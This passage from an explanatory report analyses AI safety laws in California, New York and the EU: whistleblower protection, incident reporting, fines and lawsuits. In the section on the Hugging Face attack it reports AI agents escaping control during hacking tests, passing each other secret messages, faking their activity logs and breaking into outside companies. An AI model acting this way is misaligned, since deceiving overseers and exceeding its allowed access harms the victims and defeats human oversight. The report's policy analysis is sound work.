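The danger still has to be very large. The law firm Davis Polk reports that California and New York define catastrophic risk similarly. New York defines it as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing at least $1 billion in damage. The harm must result from expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a model that escapes control, or a model that commits a serious crime, such as a cyberattack, without meaningful human intervention. If a criminal directed the attack on the hospitals and the model only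 assisted, even the evaluator's protection would be doubtful.

| What the employee reports | Employee who manages risk | Any other employee in California |
|---|---|---|
| The company broke its published framework | Section 1102.5 and SB 53 | Section 1102.5 |
| A legal release of a model that could kill hundreds by acting alone | SB 53 | Neither law |
| A legal release of a model that could kill 20 | Neither law | Neither law |

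SB 53 protects an employee's disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who manages risk and can investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. If California law applied to him, these protections would probably not have covered his messages to METR, though they might have covered earlier warnings to his managers.

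Bullock and Arnold opposed a suggestion in the state report to protect whistleblowers only if the company had broken its own policies, arguing that this would discourage companies from adopting strong ones. SB 53 avoids this problem for risk staff by protecting reports of danger as well as violations. But it may still discourage companies from adding promises to their frameworks, because the state could later fine them for breaking those promises.

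### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Polk, the state legislature had agreed to bring the act closer to California's law. Like that law, the act requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and it uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue.

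New York allows 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. New York also sets up an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, which may matter more than the shorter deadline. If the definition of an incident proves too narrow, the office may be able to clarify parts of the scheme without a new law, though it can't rewrite the statute. Large developers will pay for the office and must register with it, and the state can charge them $1,000 a day if they don't.

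For other violations, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Individuals can't sue under the act. A developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version with a justification. A chief executive could still loosen a rule that stood in the way of a release, but would have to explain the change publicly.

The act contains no whistleblower protection, but section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if it breaks no law. An engineer in New York who gave the warning about hospitals might therefore have more protection than the one in California.

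### Europe's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer their models in the EU, wherever they are based. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show that it complies in some other way.

The Code deals more directly with the weeks before a release than either American law does. Kodama and Chen report that signatories should give their evaluators enough staff, computing power and access to the model, and that the recommended access is at least 20 business days before release. Companies should also bring in independent evaluators for a new frontier model unless it is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. An evaluator who finds a flawed test ten days before a launch could cite the 20-day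 recommendation to ask for more time. But because it is a recommendation, the company could argue that a shorter period was adequate.

In Measure 8.3 of the Code, signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". For example, staff can openly challenge decisions about risk, and those who assess risk have enough independence and the right incentives to judge it without bias. The Future of Life Institute quotes another example: telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and making it easy to find, such as on the company's website. An annual reminder would take little effort and could help the many insiders in AIWI's survey who didn't know whether they had such a policy.

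The measure also lists evidence of whether a channel works. Staff should say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and they should be using the channels and getting an appropriate response. Company policies leave this evidence out, but the measure gives it only as examples in a voluntary code, and companies do not have to publish the survey results.

Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive has given employees whose contracts fall under EU law enforceable protection against retaliation. Signatories to the Code make a wider promise not to retaliate against anyone who, through work for the company, learns of a serious risk from its models and reports it to the authorities on reasonable grounds. A researcher in San Francisco whom the directive probably doesn't cover could rely on this promise, though a promise to a regulator is harder for an individual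 to enforce than a legal right. Staff can report to the European AI Office through an online tool.

### The missing federal law

The American rules depend on where an employee works. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would protect staff across the country who report law-breaking or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger from AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties.

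The bill does not appear to have become law. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported in September 2026 that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. An employee in a state with weak whistleblower protection therefore has to rely on existing federal laws, most of which cover only particular industries or kinds of wrongdoing.

### The attack that nobody had to report

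OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face about six months after SB 53 took effect. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. KQED reports that the attack did not qualify because incidents generally count only if they kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

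The second reason is debatable. Companies must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. According to Kodama and Chen, the exclusion covers tests designed to bring out deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking ability. METR's investigators found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. A regulator could have treated this as deception that the exclusion didn't cover, but it would also have had to show that the deception materially increased a catastrophic risk. That requirement may be why the attack fell below the threshold.

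OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway and let outside investigators examine it. But because the disclosure was voluntary, the company could set the terms. Mission Local reports that the investigators could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Such an assessment would show whether anyone raised a concern in May and what happened to it.

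Reporting laws also played little part in other companies' disclosures. Google announced in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Under Europe's Code, companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. That rule might have covered some of these incidents, but the European Commission could not enforce it until August.

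### What regulators have done so far

Nobody outside government can say how many incidents companies have reported in California. The California Legislature exempted those reports from public records requests, along with employees' disclosures and the summaries of risks from internal deployment. CalMatters (2025) explained that the governor and legislators can see the reports, possibly with trade secrets removed, and that the Office of Emergency Services will publish its first summary in 2027. The secrecy has a benefit, since companies and whistleblowers may tell the state more if competitors can't read what they submit.

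| Rules | In force | Reports received | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Since January 2026 | No public figures | None known |
| RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Enforceable since August 2026 | No public figures | None known |

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. She added that none of the companies had met the thresholds for reporting an incident when the legislature passed the law. If the 2027 summary lists no incidents, the reason could be that nothing serious happened, that the law defined incidents too narrowly, or that companies didn't report them.

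The most important enforcement so far relies on older law. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance but does not name SB 53. Unfair competition covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a public nuisance is something that harms a considerable number of people. These laws let the state act without showing that the attack was a "critical safety incident".

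Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses, missed signs that its agents had escaped, misled the public about its safeguards, and broke its own internal policies. OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks.

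To prove its claim that OpenAI's culture put growth ahead of safety, the state could use emails, meeting notes and staff testimony about what executives knew and when. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. A trial could show how OpenAI handled safety concerns internally, in more detail than any company has published.

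The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California was singling the company out for a problem every major AI lab had found. Pusateri also said OpenAI had published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards. The first point is partly right, because Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed break-ins by their own models. But it does not answer the claim that OpenAI had warnings and carried on, and no court has ruled on that claim yet.

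Other authorities are also using general laws. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI about the attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). At least eight states besides California were already suing the company over harm to ChatGPT users. Florida alleges that OpenAI released and marketed ChatGPT while suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). If Florida can prove this, the case would be the clearest so far of a state penalising a company for ignoring its own staff.

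The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC has not announced charges against either company in this inquiry. Its powers mainly concern unfair or deceptive practices, so a company that openly admits taking a large risk may have less to fear from it than one that promises safety and doesn't deliver it.

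### How much a fine would cost

In the earlier two-company game, a penalty changes the decision only if it exceeds what the company gains by releasing early. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day. If a new model would raise that revenue by a tenth, a two-week delay would cost the company about $77 million.

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals about 26 minutes of this company's revenue. New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation equals about 79 minutes. Either state could find several violations in one release, but California would have to find 77 and impose the maximum fine for each to match the cost of the delay. Fines this small could also encourage executives to treat violations as a business expense, much as the parents in the day-care study seem to have treated late pickups as something they could pay for.

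The EU's AI Act allows fines large enough to influence a release decision. Providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same company, the maximum would be $600 million. The delay would cost less than the expected fine if the company saw more than about a 13% chance of paying that maximum. But regulators rarely start with the maximum, and the EU has yet to show how it will use this power.

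In the California suit, the state asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once against each of the two OpenAI entities named, the total would be $400,000. The court might count many more violations, for example one for each misleading statement. The state's other demands, that OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct and that a judge order changes in how it works, could cost the company far more. An order to stop certain tests until better safeguards were in place would cause the kind of delay that executives want to avoid.

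### The dispute over stronger rules

Dario Amodei's November proposals would give the government a direct role in release decisions. According to KTVU, he wants companies to assess the risks of commercial models and let government agencies or licensed organisations test them. Evaluators inside the companies would have "employee-like access" and independently judge the companies' safety practices. The proposals would also block the training or release of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety.

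The largest change in Amodei's plan is the power to block a release. At present, a worried evaluator has to persuade the chief executive or hope that the board steps in. Under the plan, the evaluator could have an ally outside the company with the authority to stop the release. The rule would also apply to rivals, which addresses executives' fear that a careful company will only fall behind.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry steers regulation to its own advantage. Costly tests could protect Anthropic from new competitors, because a small start-up can't afford the large compliance staff that Anthropic can. Officials would also depend on the leading companies for technical advice on where to set the thresholds. Lawmakers could reduce the first problem by limiting the heaviest duties to large companies, as California and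 New York do. They could reduce the second by paying for government experts who do not rely on the companies. The rules could still be useful even though Anthropic might benefit, particularly if they could also stop Anthropic's own releases.

OpenAI proposed on 30 November that developers agree among themselves on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. An agreement could be quicker to reach than a law and easier to update, but it would need a way to check that every company was complying.

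The companies already have a looser agreement. Executives pledged to police their own models when they met Trump in late September. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the meeting as an endorsement of self-regulation over government oversight. Breaking a voluntary pledge carries no fine, so the pledge's influence depends on whether outsiders can see a company break it and whether customers, staff or investors react.

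California has continued to add rules. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, reported that Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to develop AI safety regulations. That month he also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said companies should not be able to grade their own homework.

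Some of this revives SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The law firm ZwillGen lists what SB 53 left out, including yearly outside audits, safety procedures before training, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the ability to shut a model down fully, and penalties based on the cost of computing. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since called for a stronger SB 53.

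Nobody can know whether the older bill would have prevented the attack. California alleges that OpenAI realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If so, a shutdown switch would have been little use during those days, because OpenAI didn't know it needed one. An audit might have helped, but only if the auditors had examined the weak test environment beforehand and the company had acted on what they found.

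Some opponents of SB 1047 still prefer a national law. Representative Ro Khanna told Mission Local that he did not regret opposing the bill, and he wants a federal institute to regulate the reinforcement learning he blames for the attack. A national law would set the same rules and deadlines for companies in every state. But Congress has not passed one, so rejecting state rules in favour of a federal law has so far left companies with fewer rules.

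### Whether law can create a safety culture

A law can require a company to set up a reporting channel and can punish it for firing someone who used it, but it can't easily make managers welcome bad news. The limited evidence from AI companies is recent and mixed.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* came eleven days after SB 53 took effect. The timing suggests that the law influenced the policy, although public criticism of OpenAI's old exit agreements had already given the company a reason to improve its procedures. The policy sets no deadline for reviewing an AI safety concern, but SB 53 entitles staff who manage risk to monthly updates when they report a catastrophic danger through the company's anonymous channel, so an evaluator, for example, can find out whether anyone is investigating.

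OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the new legal requirements. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its safety work and included practices beyond what the law required. Keeping two documents lets OpenAI separate its legal duties from its other commitments, so staff who cite the Preparedness Framework may be citing a promise that carries no penalty if broken. Less than two months later, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The example shows that publishing a framework proves little about daily practice, although it would be unfair to expect a document to stop an attack.

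Making frameworks binding has not stopped companies from weakening them either. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, KQED reports. Anthropic did not blame SB 53 for its own change, but now that frameworks are binding, a company's lawyers have a reason to ask for weaker wording than its safety staff want, such as "may" instead of "will".

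A company's public statements about its safeguards can later help a state bring a case against it. California's claim that OpenAI misled the public depends on what the company had said about its monitoring and its secure test environments. The state would have had a harder case if OpenAI had promised nothing. An executive who signs such a statement therefore has a personal reason to ask staff whether it is true, which gives anyone who knows it isn't a good opportunity to say so.

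Legal risk can also make people write less down. OpenAI told California about more than 80 losses of control, and the state included the number in its lawsuit. Other companies may respond by counting fewer incidents or having lawyers review every internal report. Bonta's office would answer that the suit punishes secrecy as much as candour, because OpenAI withheld most of the details the office had asked for. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA partly because doing so can spare them a penalty. States could encourage similar honesty from AI companies by reducing penalties for incidents they report promptly and in full, while keeping penalties for those they hide.

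The best evidence that law can change behaviour comes from other workplaces, where the right to sue over retaliatory firing reduced injuries but statutes with light penalties had little effect. SB 53's penalties are light for companies of this size. Because of the law's secrecy, an evaluator deciding whether to report a danger also can't look up how the state treated people who reported earlier.
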